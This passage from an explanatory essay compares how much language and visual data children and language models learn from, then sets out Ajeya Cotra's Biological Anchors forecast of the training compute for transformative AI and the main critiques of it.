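| GPT-3 (2020) | 5 × 10¹¹ | 1,250 | 17,000 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1.4 × 10¹² | 3,500 | 47,000 |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 3.6 × 10¹³ | 90,000 | 1.2 million |

Frank estimated that language models are trained on three to five orders of magnitude more words than a child encounters. By 2025 the gap was closer to five or six orders of magnitude, because developers had greatly enlarged their training sets while children's exposure to language had stayed about the same.

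The amount of language a person encounters doesn't work as a threshold for human-level AI. Google's BERT, released in 2018, trained on 3.3 billion words, about eight times Frank's highest figure for a 20-year-old, and it was not human-level AI. Frank's lower limit also counts against the idea, because a child who has heard a tenth as many words as a classmate can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. Within the human range, the quantity of language doesn't seem to determine general ability.

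Frank suggests three explanations for why people need so little data. Evolution may have given infants some knowledge of objects and agents, or a brain structure that acquires it quickly. Children also see and touch the things that words refer to. Much of what they hear is conversation, in which adults simplify their speech and respond to the child. He adds that part of the gap may come from testing, since experimenters usually give children simple tasks with plenty of help and give models hard ones.

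### Training models on a child's ration of words

Unlike the raw ratio, the yearly BabyLM competition holds the quantity of language fixed. Since 2023 its entrants have trained language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth edition, which added Dutch and Chinese to English.

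Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report results for 32 models. For the first time, the organisers limited repetition because they thought it implausible that a child relives the same sentence hundreds of times. A model in the 100-million-word track could train on at most a billion words in total, counting repeats. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) distinguishes corpus size from cumulative exposure, which includes repeats. The ratio of a model's word count to a child's can change tenfold depending on which measure it uses.

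Some of the models told grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had trained on trillions of tokens. But on a test of basic knowledge about the world, the models scored within several points of the 50% that guessing gives. All of them fell short of people on a standard set of language-understanding tasks. The organisers had hoped to replace some of the testing with plain instructions, but the models hadn't learned to pick up a task from a prompt. Earlier research suggests that the circuits for this develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A separate paper at the same workshop found that models trained on 100 million words were well behind children at noticing when a speaker is being unhelpful or irrelevant.

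So the size of the data gap depends on the skill. Current methods can almost close it for English grammar, but they need many times more language than a child does for common sense and for learning a task from instructions.

The competition also offers a rough check on Frank's explanations. Many entrants imitated childhood by presenting easy text before hard text, but changes to the model's design or training objective worked better. In a new track, models could learn from the feedback of a larger "teacher" model, but they generally scored lower than models trained on text alone. Combining text with pictures hasn't helped so far either. No entry in the picture track beat the organisers' baselines in 2024, and neither did the only entry in 2025. These results are weak evidence against the importance of conversation and sight, because a language model that marks stories is a poor substitute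 for a parent, and Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the picture track's rules held its entrants back. A study described in Scientific American had more success with richer material. Its simple model learned to match words to images from just 61 hours of natural footage and sound, with no built-in assumptions about how words work.

Progress has been uneven. The best model in the 2025 100-million-word track averaged 58.4 on language tasks, below the 63 reached by the organisers' versions of the previous year's winner.

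### What a four-year-old has seen

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, rejects the premise that children get less data. He wants to include what they see. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records an early version of his calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and each eye sends signals to the brain along a million nerve fibres. If each fibre carries ten bytes a second, the total is:

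16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

A large language model trains on 10¹³ tokens, which is 2 × 10¹³ bytes at two bytes per token. The child's total is 50 times as large. LeCun concluded that text contains too little information to teach a machine how the world works, and he has since founded a company, AMI, that trains models on video.

By 2026, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun was putting all the text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes and a four-year-old's visual input at about the same. His formula gives this lower figure for the child if each fibre carries one byte per second instead of ten. With these revised estimates, the child no longer has a fiftyfold lead.

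The newer rate is probably more accurate. In 2006 Koch and colleagues measured the signals leaving guinea-pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second, or roughly ten bits a second per fibre. If the second eye adds only 20%, since both eyes see much the same scene, the child takes in about 9 × 10¹³ bytes by the age of four.

If the visual signal is measured by its information content, the text should be too. English is so predictable that each letter contains only about one bit of information. A typical token therefore contains about four bits, although a computer may use sixteen to store it. By this measure, Qwen3's training data contains only about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of information.

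| Way of counting | Child's vision by age four (bytes) | Text (bytes) | Child's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's earlier figures | 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹³ | 50 times |
| LeCun's 2026 figures | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ | none |
| Estimated information, with Qwen3's data | 9 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹³ | 5 times |

Even the last row overstates what a child could learn from, since a child may look at the same bedroom for hours and learn little after the first minute. LeCun accepts that video is more redundant than text, but says this kind of learning needs that redundancy.

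The estimates differ even more when everything is converted into tokens. *Data and "tokens" a 30 year old human "trains" on* adds up the raw input to the senses over 30 years, divides it by five bytes per token and gets 31,728 trillion tokens, nearly 900 times Qwen3's total. Its author calls this a high upper bound and expects most of the data to be compressible. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), puts all sensory input from birth to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. By his estimate, Qwen3 trained on at least dozens of times more tokens than a person takes in, and perhaps thousands of times more. The two estimates cover different ages, but that explains less than a factor of two. Nearly all the rest of the gap comes from how much of the raw signal each writer thinks is worth keeping.

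Patel's more basic objection is that a child blind from birth would score zero on LeCun's count, yet blind people are as intelligent as anyone else. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading may take in much less language than his estimate of 200 million tokens by adulthood, and they too reach full general intelligence. The blind child's case shows that a learner can go without almost everything LeCun counts, but not that language alone is enough, because the child still has touch, hearing and a body to explore with.

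### Whether a bigger model could learn from less

A popular explanation of why people need less text than AI models combines the two comparisons. Larger models need less data to reach a given loss, and the brain, with 100 trillion synapses, may be a very large model. Chinchilla learned from 20 tokens per parameter, while a well-read 20-year-old has something like 250,000 synapses for each word heard or read. Perhaps AI developers could match human data efficiency by using more parameters relative to training data.

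Patel tested this idea with the equation that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to Chinchilla and similar models. It treats the reducible part of the loss as the sum of two amounts, one from having too few parameters and one from having too little data. In a model that makes the best use of its compute, the two amounts are similar. An infinitely large model would remove the first, so the second could almost double without raising the total. Because the second amount changes slowly with data, the model could reach the same loss with about a tenth as many tokens. A factor of ten explains little of a gap of 90,000 or more, and Patel infers that humans are "on a different scaling curve altogether".

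That is a good argument against expecting size alone to close the gap. It is weaker as a claim about what neural networks can do, because it extends a curve fitted to ordinary training runs to a case far outside them. Developers had little reason to economise on text in those runs, because text was cheap. Developers who do economise have managed to train with less text. In *NanoGPT Slowrun Achieves 10x Data Efficiency Breakthrough in Language Model Training*, sdpmas describes a group of models with 18 billion parameters in total that learned from 100 million tokens and matched a standard model trained on a billion. That is a tenfold saving at finite size, with 180 parameters for every token.

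Another approach is to generate more varied training text. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write new documents related to those in its training set, then added them to the data. This achieved up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have brought. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) studies models that run text through the same layers repeatedly, which adds computation without adding parameters. These methods all use more compute to reduce the data needed. They suggest that part of the gap between models and children exists because developers chose to save compute rather than data, but a tenfold saving in data would still leave models using thousands of times as much as a child.

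### What people conclude from the ratio

*AI Learning Efficiency* treats the data gap as proof that language models are not on the way to general intelligence. It estimates that a child would hear only 105 million words in four years, even at a "ludicrously high" 100 words a minute for twelve hours a day, and argues that a general intelligence would learn as efficiently as a child. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, in *Brains over Bots*, also attributes the difference to how children learn rather than how much input they receive. Frank accepts the gap but treats it as an opportunity. He writes that developers may run out of good text and could do better by finding out what makes human learners efficient.

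The ratio is compatible with all of this. If people can learn from 10⁸ words, some method of doing so exists. Whether that is discouraging or encouraging depends on how hard the method is to find, which the size of the gap does not indicate.

The comparison also depends on when we start counting examples. A trained language model can often use an unfamiliar notation after one example in its prompt, which resembles human learning if its training counts as its upbringing. Patel considers a similar defence, that pretraining plays the role evolution played for people. He replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store a trained network that takes up terabytes. (At two bits per base, the genome holds less than one gigabyte, which strengthens his argument.) He adds that even after pretraining, developers pay hundreds of experts to write examples of each new professional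 skill, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language.

Yet Patel thinks AI can do a great deal of valuable work despite this inefficiency. A person could never finish reading every public program on the internet to become a competent developer, but an AI company can pay for that training once and spread the cost over billions of uses. He expects the gap to matter most in jobs that keep producing problems unlike anything in the training data. He says the leading companies plan to handle those jobs by first automating AI research and then having the automated researchers work on data efficiency.

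## The Biological Anchors report: six estimates of the training compute needed

How much experience a learner needs is also the biggest unknown in the best-known forecast based on the brain, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, by Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra (2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, and most people call the report Biological Anchors or Bio Anchors. It estimated how much computation it would take to train a program as capable as a brain, and when somebody could afford it.

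Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on economic growth. As she explained in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), the world economy doubles roughly every 25 years, and transformative AI would make it double every two and a half. She forecast the year when it becomes affordable to run the computation needed to train a single model that would have this effect once people copied it and used it everywhere. Transformative AI could arrive earlier if several specialised models together had the same effect, or later if developers lacked suitable data.

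The calculation has four inputs: the compute that training would take with 2020 algorithms, the rate at which better algorithms reduce that amount, the price of compute, and the most a developer would spend. The first is by far the least certain. Cotra's estimate of it combines six biological comparisons and spans about 22 orders of magnitude. She released the report as a draft, and in the accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described its numbers as "very much in flux".

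### One human lifetime

The smallest estimate assumes that a machine could learn about as efficiently as a child. Cotra multiplied Carlsmith's central figure for the brain's speed by the time a person takes to reach peak productivity, about 32 years:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

That is only about ten times the compute that DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Cotra thought the estimate was much too low. AlphaStar had needed the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes of play, and GPT-3 had trained on as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes, yet neither came close to transforming an economy. She also noted that manufactured things tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts. She raised the estimate a thousandfold, "somewhat arbitrarily", to 10²⁷.

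Cotra then reasoned that, since AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train, some company would probably have built transformative AI by 2020 if that much compute were enough. She therefore ruled out every amount below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and partly discounted those up to 10²⁷, which raised the median of the lifetime estimate to 10²⁸. People who expected transformative AI within about five years complained that she trusted markets too much. She conceded to Filan that the adjustment comes close to ruling out their view in advance.

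The 32 years are easy to check, and Carlsmith's figure for the brain's computing speed at least starts from biological measurements. The idea that training an AI should take about as much computation as a brain performs during childhood is an analogy, and the factor of 1,000 is Cotra's judgement.

### A neural network as powerful as a brain

Three more estimates ask what it would cost to train an ordinary neural network of roughly the brain's power. They share a formula:

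training FLOP = F × H × K × Pᵅ

F is the computation the model does per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in one second (three or four words, for a language model). P is the number of parameters, and K × Pᵅ is the number of examples the model must learn from. H, the horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds of experience in each example.

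For F, Cotra chose 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain. She based this on two judgements. The first was that human designs are often a couple of orders of magnitude worse than evolution's, as cameras are compared with eyes. The second was that a transformative model could probably do without some of the brain's abilities, which might save one order of magnitude.

To estimate P, she considered how much computation existing networks did per parameter and how many times a second a model would have to respond to keep pace with a person. This gave a range of 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She chose about 30, which implies 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, within Carlsmith's range for the number of synapses.

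The values of K and α have the best empirical support. Cotra relied mainly on the scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020, and in a worked example she used 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α. But GPT-3 was then the largest model used to test the trend, and her hypothetical network has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters.

With a horizon of 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds, the sum is:

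1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples

10¹⁶ FLOP per second × 32,000 seconds × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP

The model would be trained on about 660 billion years of experience. Cotra combined probability distributions instead of single central values, and her median for this case is somewhat lower, at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

### Horizon length

Horizon length is the average amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made a model better or worse. A language model predicts a word and is immediately scored against the actual word, so its horizon is about a second. In the interview with Filan, Cotra contrasted this with a program trained on a ten-minute game whose result comes only at the end, and with a student who works on a maths problem for an hour before looking up the answer. For an animal under natural selection, the test is whether it reproduces, which may take years.

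If everything else stays the same, a task with a one-hour horizon takes 3,600 times as much compute to learn as a task with a one-second horizon. Cotra called horizon length "currently my biggest source of uncertainty" and split the possibilities into three ranges. The short one runs from one second to 17 minutes, the medium one to 12 days, and the long one to 32 years. (She prints 8.8 hours as the start of the long range, but the median she gives for it, one year, only fits a start of 12 days.)

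Her medians for the total compute are 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons, 3 × 10³⁴ for medium and 10³⁸ for long. The totals grow by a factor of about 3,000 at each step, even though only H differs between the three cases and its median grows by a factor of 1,000. This suggests that she rounded the totals heavily.

The argument for short horizons is that a lot of useful work comes in small pieces. To automate customer service calls, a developer could train a model to predict text, then to imitate recorded calls, and finally to earn good ratings from customers. Each step gives the model feedback within minutes. Cotra thought methods like this could automate more than 5% of human work, measured by economic value, or make it much more efficient. Several researchers told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the compute needed to train a transformative model.

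Cotra expected that such a model would also have to pick up new skills about as quickly as a person does. Standard training methods need far more examples than people do, and this hadn't improved much for decades. Developers might therefore have to use these methods to train a model that develops its own, better way of learning, which is called meta-learning. It could take months of experience to find out which of two models learns better. In evolution, the same comparison between animals took about a generation, which is why Cotra considered horizons of a year or more.

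Cotra tested the idea on video games. A person needs a few hours to learn an unfamiliar game well, so she set the horizon at one hour and assumed a model with 3 billion parameters and brainpower somewhere between a bee's and a mouse's. (Her printed calculation uses 100 billion parameters, but its total matches 3 billion.) Training the model would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $200 million at 2020 prices. Cotra suggested this might explain why nobody had built a model that learned new games as quickly as a person. That is reasonable, but we would also see no such model if meta-learning didn't work with any amount of compute.

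Developers may also be able to shorten a horizon by giving a model early feedback, much as parents praise a child for brushing her teeth instead of waiting decades to see the results. Skills learned over short periods may also carry over to longer ones. OpenAI's program for the game Dota had a horizon of about two minutes, but it beat people at games that typically last about twenty, because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

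A transformative model would probably need skills of many lengths, and the average length depends heavily on the mix. In one of Cotra's scenarios, a fixed share of the training examples goes to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on from one second up to 32 years. With a share of 80%, the effective horizon is 15 minutes. Lowering the share to 20% raises the horizon to 4.4 years and multiplies the training compute by about 150,000.

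The horizon length, which separates the three estimates, is a matter of judgement. Nobody had measured the right value, and it may not be possible to. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a summary of later research, tentatively concludes that horizon length can't be used in practice to estimate the compute for transformative AI. Researchers have trouble measuring it accurately, and techniques such as presenting easy examples first can save compute in ways the formula omits.

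### The information in the genome

The human genome holds about 750 million bytes. Evolution searched over possible genomes, a far smaller space than that of all possible brains, so Cotra considered a model with one parameter for each byte of the genome. She kept F at 10¹⁶ FLOP and set the horizon between one and 32 years. The median is 3 × 10³³ FLOP, far below the long-horizon estimate, because the model has so few parameters.

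Cotra was sceptical of the analogy that treats the genome's measured byte count as a model's parameter count. Such a model would do millions of FLOP per parameter at each step, while typical networks do between 1 and 100. She found the genome more useful for guessing how much of an ordinary network's training would need long horizons.

Even then, the video game example counts against it. Mice and humans have genomes of about the same size. If the genome determined the number of examples, the training run she priced at $200 million would cost only $2 million or $3 million. By 2020, researchers had tried meta-learning in various ways without producing a model that could learn complex new games as people do.

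### The whole of evolution

The largest estimate covers everything that animals' nervous systems have computed since the first neurons:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The calculation treats a nematode, a tiny worm, as the typical animal. By Cotra's figures, the world's nematodes together perform about 10²⁵ FLOP/s, slightly more than all living humans. The estimate of when neurons first appeared is based on evidence about when groups of animals diverged. The nematode population and each worm's computing speed are rough estimates, and Cotra wrote, "I have not investigated these estimates very thoroughly."

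Cotra believed that engineers could improve on natural selection fairly easily, for instance by using smaller populations or clearer tests of ability. She still left the median at 10⁴¹, calling this "an easy fudge" to make up for computation she might have missed, such as simulating the DNA of early animals.

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects other people's attempts to do better. One common objection is that animals evolved in an environment, so a computer that reran evolution would have to simulate that environment too. Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's report, made this point without putting a number on it. The forecaster Nuño Sempere suggested looking at existing simulations, such as the game Minecraft or a supercomputer model of the atmosphere. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running the hardware for either one for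 a billion years would take between 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is negligible beside 10⁴¹. But neither simulation could hold 10²¹ worms or food for them, so this doesn't show that simulating a suitable environment would take little compute.

At the other extreme, a blogger called meanderingmoose proposed simulating molecules. Ten billion people with 10²⁸ atoms each, at one FLOP per atom per second, come to 10³⁸ FLOP/s. Multiplying that by a million for other life and the environment, and by 10¹⁶ seconds, gives 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt object that the factor of a million is arbitrary, that one FLOP per atom is far too low, and that many of those atoms probably had nothing to do with the evolution of intelligence.

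Ege Erdil used Landauer's principle, which Carlsmith had applied to the brain, to calculate the maximum number of bits that the energy reaching Earth in a year could erase. Erdil then reduced that maximum by about eleven orders of magnitude, because real physical systems are inefficient and most of the energy does nothing for evolution. This gave 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the rate at which a human brain or body turns energy into computation. They got 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the brain's rate and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the body's, and they propose the second as an upper bound.

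The evolution of intelligence on Earth may also have been a matter of luck. Intelligent beings can only observe a history that produced them, even if most planets like Earth never produce any, so a typical attempt might need much more computation than ours did. Erdil estimated that this could raise the compute needed by as much as six orders of magnitude. But the correction disappears if all the abilities that matter for general intelligence evolved in the past 10 million years, as Erdil also argued, because in the model behind the estimate the last very unlikely step should have come about 300 million years ago.

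Marius Hobbhahn kept the estimate but wanted to give it less weight, 3%, because evolution is such an inefficient way to search.

Part of the disagreement is about what the anchor should measure. Erdil asked how much computing evolution could have done, while the simulation proposals concern how much engineers would need to repeat it. Ahuja and Schmidt note that the critics don't separate the two. Who is right hardly matters for the date of transformative AI, because even 10⁴⁰ FLOP is far more than Cotra expected anyone to be able to afford by 2050. Raising the figure mainly affects her probabilities for later decades.

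### How much weight each anchor gets

Cotra gave each anchor a probability of being the right guide to the compute required. The medians below are for training with 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Learning somewhat less efficient than a child's | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
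| Genome | One parameter per byte of the genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | A search as costly as natural selection | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than any anchor implies | no estimate | 10% |

Other sources give different figures. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) mentions five anchors and puts evolution at 10⁴⁵ FLOP. A summary from Epoch AI gives 15% to short horizons and 20% to long ones.

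Cotra told Filan that choosing the weights was "the most subjective and fraught part of the exercise". She worked partly from the top down, starting with a 90% chance that the compute in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough, and an 80% chance for the long-horizon anchor. She then gave 35% to the three anchors needing the least compute and 30% to medium horizons, which she considered the most likely. That left 15% for long horizons, to bring the total to 80%, and 10% for evolution, to bring it to 90%.

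Cotra also said how far a reasonable person might differ from her. She could imagine someone defending 25% for "none of these", though not 50%. She gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon compute or less would be enough, but could see how someone might say one-third. With one-third, the model would give transformative AI much less than an even chance by 2050, so the headline date depends on this probability.

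### When the compute becomes affordable

The other three inputs are easier to connect to data. For algorithmic progress, Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 OpenAI study of image classifiers. By 2019, the best method needed 44 times less compute to match a program from 2012, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed that the requirement for transformative AI would halve more slowly, every two to three years, because researchers can work directly on a benchmark score but couldn't measure their progress on a transformative model that nobody had built.

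She cautioned that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". She also set a limit on how far algorithms could improve for each anchor, and told Filan she had made those limits up with "basically nothing to go on".

Another problem, which Filan pointed out, is that the estimates of the brain's speed and the amount of data needed don't depend much on how good algorithms were in 2020. Cotra agreed that someone could have made much the same calculation in 1960, got a similar number, and then subtracted sixty years of progress from it. She replied that her range is wide enough to absorb the error. Ten years of progress at her assumed rate is worth roughly one order of magnitude, which is small next to the 22 her range spans.

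She assumed that the cost of a given amount of compute would halve about every two and a half years and eventually level off. Hardware had improved by twelve orders of magnitude in 75 years, and she guessed it would improve by six more in the next 80.

Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run would start at $1 billion in 2025 and double every two and a half years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP, or about $1 trillion, around 2050. She justified this ceiling by comparing it with past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. Some readers told her it was absurdly high, and others said it was far less than transformative AI would be worth.

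A simplified calculation for 2050 combines these inputs. In 2020, a dollar bought at most about 10¹⁷ FLOP. If the price of compute halves twelve times by 2050, a dollar will buy 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and $1 trillion will buy 4 × 10³². If better algorithms also halve the compute required twelve times, that $1 trillion of compute will be equivalent to about 1.6 × 10³⁶ FLOP used with 2020 algorithms. This is enough for the median medium-horizon run, but only about a sixtieth of what the median long-horizon run needs. Cotra's own figure would be lower, because she assumes that prices and algorithms improve more slowly as they approach their limits.

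The model's probability for each year is the share of the compute distribution that lies below the amount affordable that year. Cotra also let the 10% for "none of these" shrink to 3% by 2100, to allow for a breakthrough that made a previously impossible training run feasible.

### The resulting dates

According to Epoch AI's summary, the model gives transformative AI a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalls that her estimate for 2036 was roughly 15%.

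She thought the model probably overstated the chance of an early arrival, since regulation or other obstacles could delay it. She thought it understated the chance for later decades, because by then researchers might have found a route that didn't depend on scaling up the algorithms of 2020.

The estimate for 2036 mattered most to Open Philanthropy, which had been working on the assumption that the chance of transformative AI by then was at least 10%. This estimate is also more sensitive to the model's assumptions than the median is. When Cotra gave all the anchors equal weight, the median hardly moved, but the probabilities for the next five and ten years changed a good deal. Higher assumed spending also raised the early probabilities. In the version of the spreadsheet she used in her interview with Filan, the probability for 2036 rose from 20% to 25% if spending doubled every year. If developers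 were already willing to spend $100 billion instead of $1 billion, the probability of transformative AI within five years rose from 3% to 10%.

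## Objections to Biological Anchors and its record by 2026

Cotra's critics doubted that the brain's computation is any guide to how much computation an AI needs, and some thought her forecast date depended far more on a few growth rates than on the anchors. They mostly did not dispute her arithmetic. By 2026 there were six years of data on the growth rates, but very little on the anchors.

### Watts and operations

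The best-known criticism of Cotra's report is Eliezer Yudkowsky's fictional dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (December 2021). The blogger Scott Alexander quotes it at length in *Biological Anchors* (2022), an essay with the same name as the report.

Yudkowsky argued that the brain's computation is no better a guide to when human-level AI will arrive than its energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. We know that a brain spends its energy pumping ions out of nerve cells and that a chip spends it on current through transistors, so neither figure helps to predict the other. Yudkowsky argued that brains and AI systems use computation just as differently, and that comparing their operations seems more sensible only because we don't know how either turns computation into thought.

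If he is right, better measurements of the brain don't help estimate how much computation a machine needs. That amount could be almost anything, even if Carlsmith's range is accurate.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved systematically as it used more power, if machines were only now approaching the brain's power consumption, and if machines that used as much power as an insect had roughly insect-like abilities. He thought computation met the equivalent conditions.

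The first condition has good support, since models improve predictably with compute. This shows that more compute helps, but a forecaster also needs a reason to think that the brain's amount is enough. The insect comparison could provide that reason, but it is the weakest part of the reply. Cotra judged DeepMind's StarCraft program to be about as impressive as a honeybee, which has similar computing power, and Alexander asked what they were supposed to be impressive at.

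Alexander illustrated the problem with an imaginary Victorian scientist who wants to predict space travel. The Moon travels through space, so the scientist works out when ships will be as big as the Moon, estimating its width at 350 kilometres (a tenth of the true figure). The largest ship of 1858 was 200 metres long. If length doubles every 18 years, ships will reach 350 kilometres in 2052. Alexander chose the numbers so that this date would match Cotra's median.

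The analogy isn't quite fair to Cotra, as Alexander recognised. Making a ship longer doesn't bring it closer to space, but more compute lets a researcher search longer for a design that works, even if nobody understands it. With enough compute, someone could in principle rerun evolution.

### Better algorithms or different ones

Cotra's calculation applies the training methods of 2020 at an enormous scale, adjusting a network of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters about 10¹³ times. Yudkowsky thought that if AI arrived as late as 2040, developers would have built it with methods nobody yet knew. Cotra did allow for better algorithms, but only as a steady reduction in the compute required.

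Yudkowsky tested that rate of reduction against the past. If the requirement halves every two to three years, someone using 2006 techniques should have been able to match any AI of 2021 with about fifty times the compute. But researchers in 2006 were only beginning to train networks with several layers, and it seems unlikely that fifty times the compute would have given them GPT-3.

Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra, cited evidence from chess. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less computation than the actual winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of much more than 1,000, which suggests that hardware mattered more. But software seems far more important for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs could not realistically have reached it on any hardware. The measured value of better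 algorithms therefore depends on how hard the target is.

Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested that each algorithm improves with compute up to some point and then stalls, and that new algorithms mostly raise that point. If researchers always find a suitable new algorithm soon after the hardware for it arrives, the best method available each year could follow a smooth trend even if no single method does. Vanessa Kosoy asked why such a smooth relation would hold across very different algorithms, and nobody had a good answer. Carl Shulman defended the emphasis on hardware, arguing that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. His view that new methods follow new hardware was one of two arguments that persuaded Alexander to take the report seriously. The other was that nature usually outperforms human designs by only a few orders of magnitude,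 although the examples he relied on varied by five orders of magnitude.

Yudkowsky also thought that a new method would probably need less compute than Cotra expected, because training would become less like evolution's blind search and more like a child's learning, though it might need more. He declined to give a probability distribution, but said his behaviour implied a median well before 2050.

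His use of history is less convincing. He cited Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away, and noted that Cotra's median was 32 years away. Matthew Barnett fitted a line to a collection of past forecasts, and it matched the rule poorly until he removed every prediction later than 2100. Even a good match would not have shown which of Cotra's inputs was wrong.

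Yudkowsky also treated Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* as a failed forecast of human-level AI by 2010. But in the passage that commenters traced, Moravec was predicting when hardware would have enough computing power for it. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that level before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030.

### Karnofsky's bounds

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with many of the criticisms. He conceded that Cotra's model "acts as if" developers will get transformative AI by brute-force trial and error, with compute as the only serious obstacle, an assumption he thought would almost certainly prove wrong. He expected narrow systems to bring in money and data, broaden gradually, and eventually automate enough research to transform the economy, without any single giant training run.

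He used the model to decide which probabilities were hard to defend. He gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2060, because by then developers would be able to afford "some absurdly big training runs" and would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He could understand anyone who said 25% or 75%, but not someone well outside that range. He put the chance at two in three by 2100, when even the evolution anchor might be affordable. He put it at 10% or more by 2036, and had little sympathy for anyone who went above 50% for that date.

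These bounds require less accuracy from the anchors than a precise date does. If the true requirement is anywhere below the evolution anchor, his argument about 2100 still works. But it assumes that compute can eventually substitute for understanding. To rerun evolution, engineers would need a set of possible designs that includes an intelligent one, a way to search that set and an environment to test the candidates in. Nobody knows how to specify these things, so being able to pay for the computation doesn't guarantee the result.

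The limit he set on the probability for 2036 now looks the least accurate. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the discussion had moved by early 2026 to dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Putting the probability for 2036 above 50% had become an ordinary opinion.

### Which inputs matter

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model depended on one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper for decades, as it had under Moore's law. If it does, somebody will eventually be able to afford the computing that even the highest anchor requires, so it won't matter much which anchor is right. With no further hardware progress, Cotra's 78% probability of transformative AI by 2100 falls to 34%. About three orders of magnitude of progress raises it to 52%.

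A commenter replied that this is to be expected. Cotra had spread her probability over about twenty orders of magnitude, so each extra order of magnitude of compute adds about six percentage points, wherever it comes from. Alexander wasn't persuaded by the objection either, since every forecast makes some assumptions.

Nostalgebraist also complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things. She had based her forecast of algorithmic progress mostly on one paper about image classifiers, and said she had spent less time on that forecast than on any other main input. In 2026 Alexander concluded that nostalgebraist's side remark had identified the model's biggest error.

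In 2022 Alexander tried the spreadsheet with his own inputs. He changed the anchors' weights, cut the maximum spending to 0.1% of GDP, and assumed slower economic growth and slower hardware progress but faster algorithms. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, but some of his changes offset others, so the small shift is only weak evidence that the forecast is robust. He was also bothered that so many rough guesses led to dates near 2050, where surveys and other forecasters had already put human-level AI. He concluded that the report should change his view by more than "literally zero", but not by much, because it was so close to what he already believed.

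The spreadsheet could also make the forecast look more certain than it was, because Cotra gave the compute requirement a wide probability distribution but entered the growth rates as single values. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) argues that including uncertainty in the growth rates would spread the forecast dates out much further, and that the model might then do little to narrow anyone's expectations. Marius Hobbhahn made the same criticism and also expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed.

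### The revisions of 2022 and 2023

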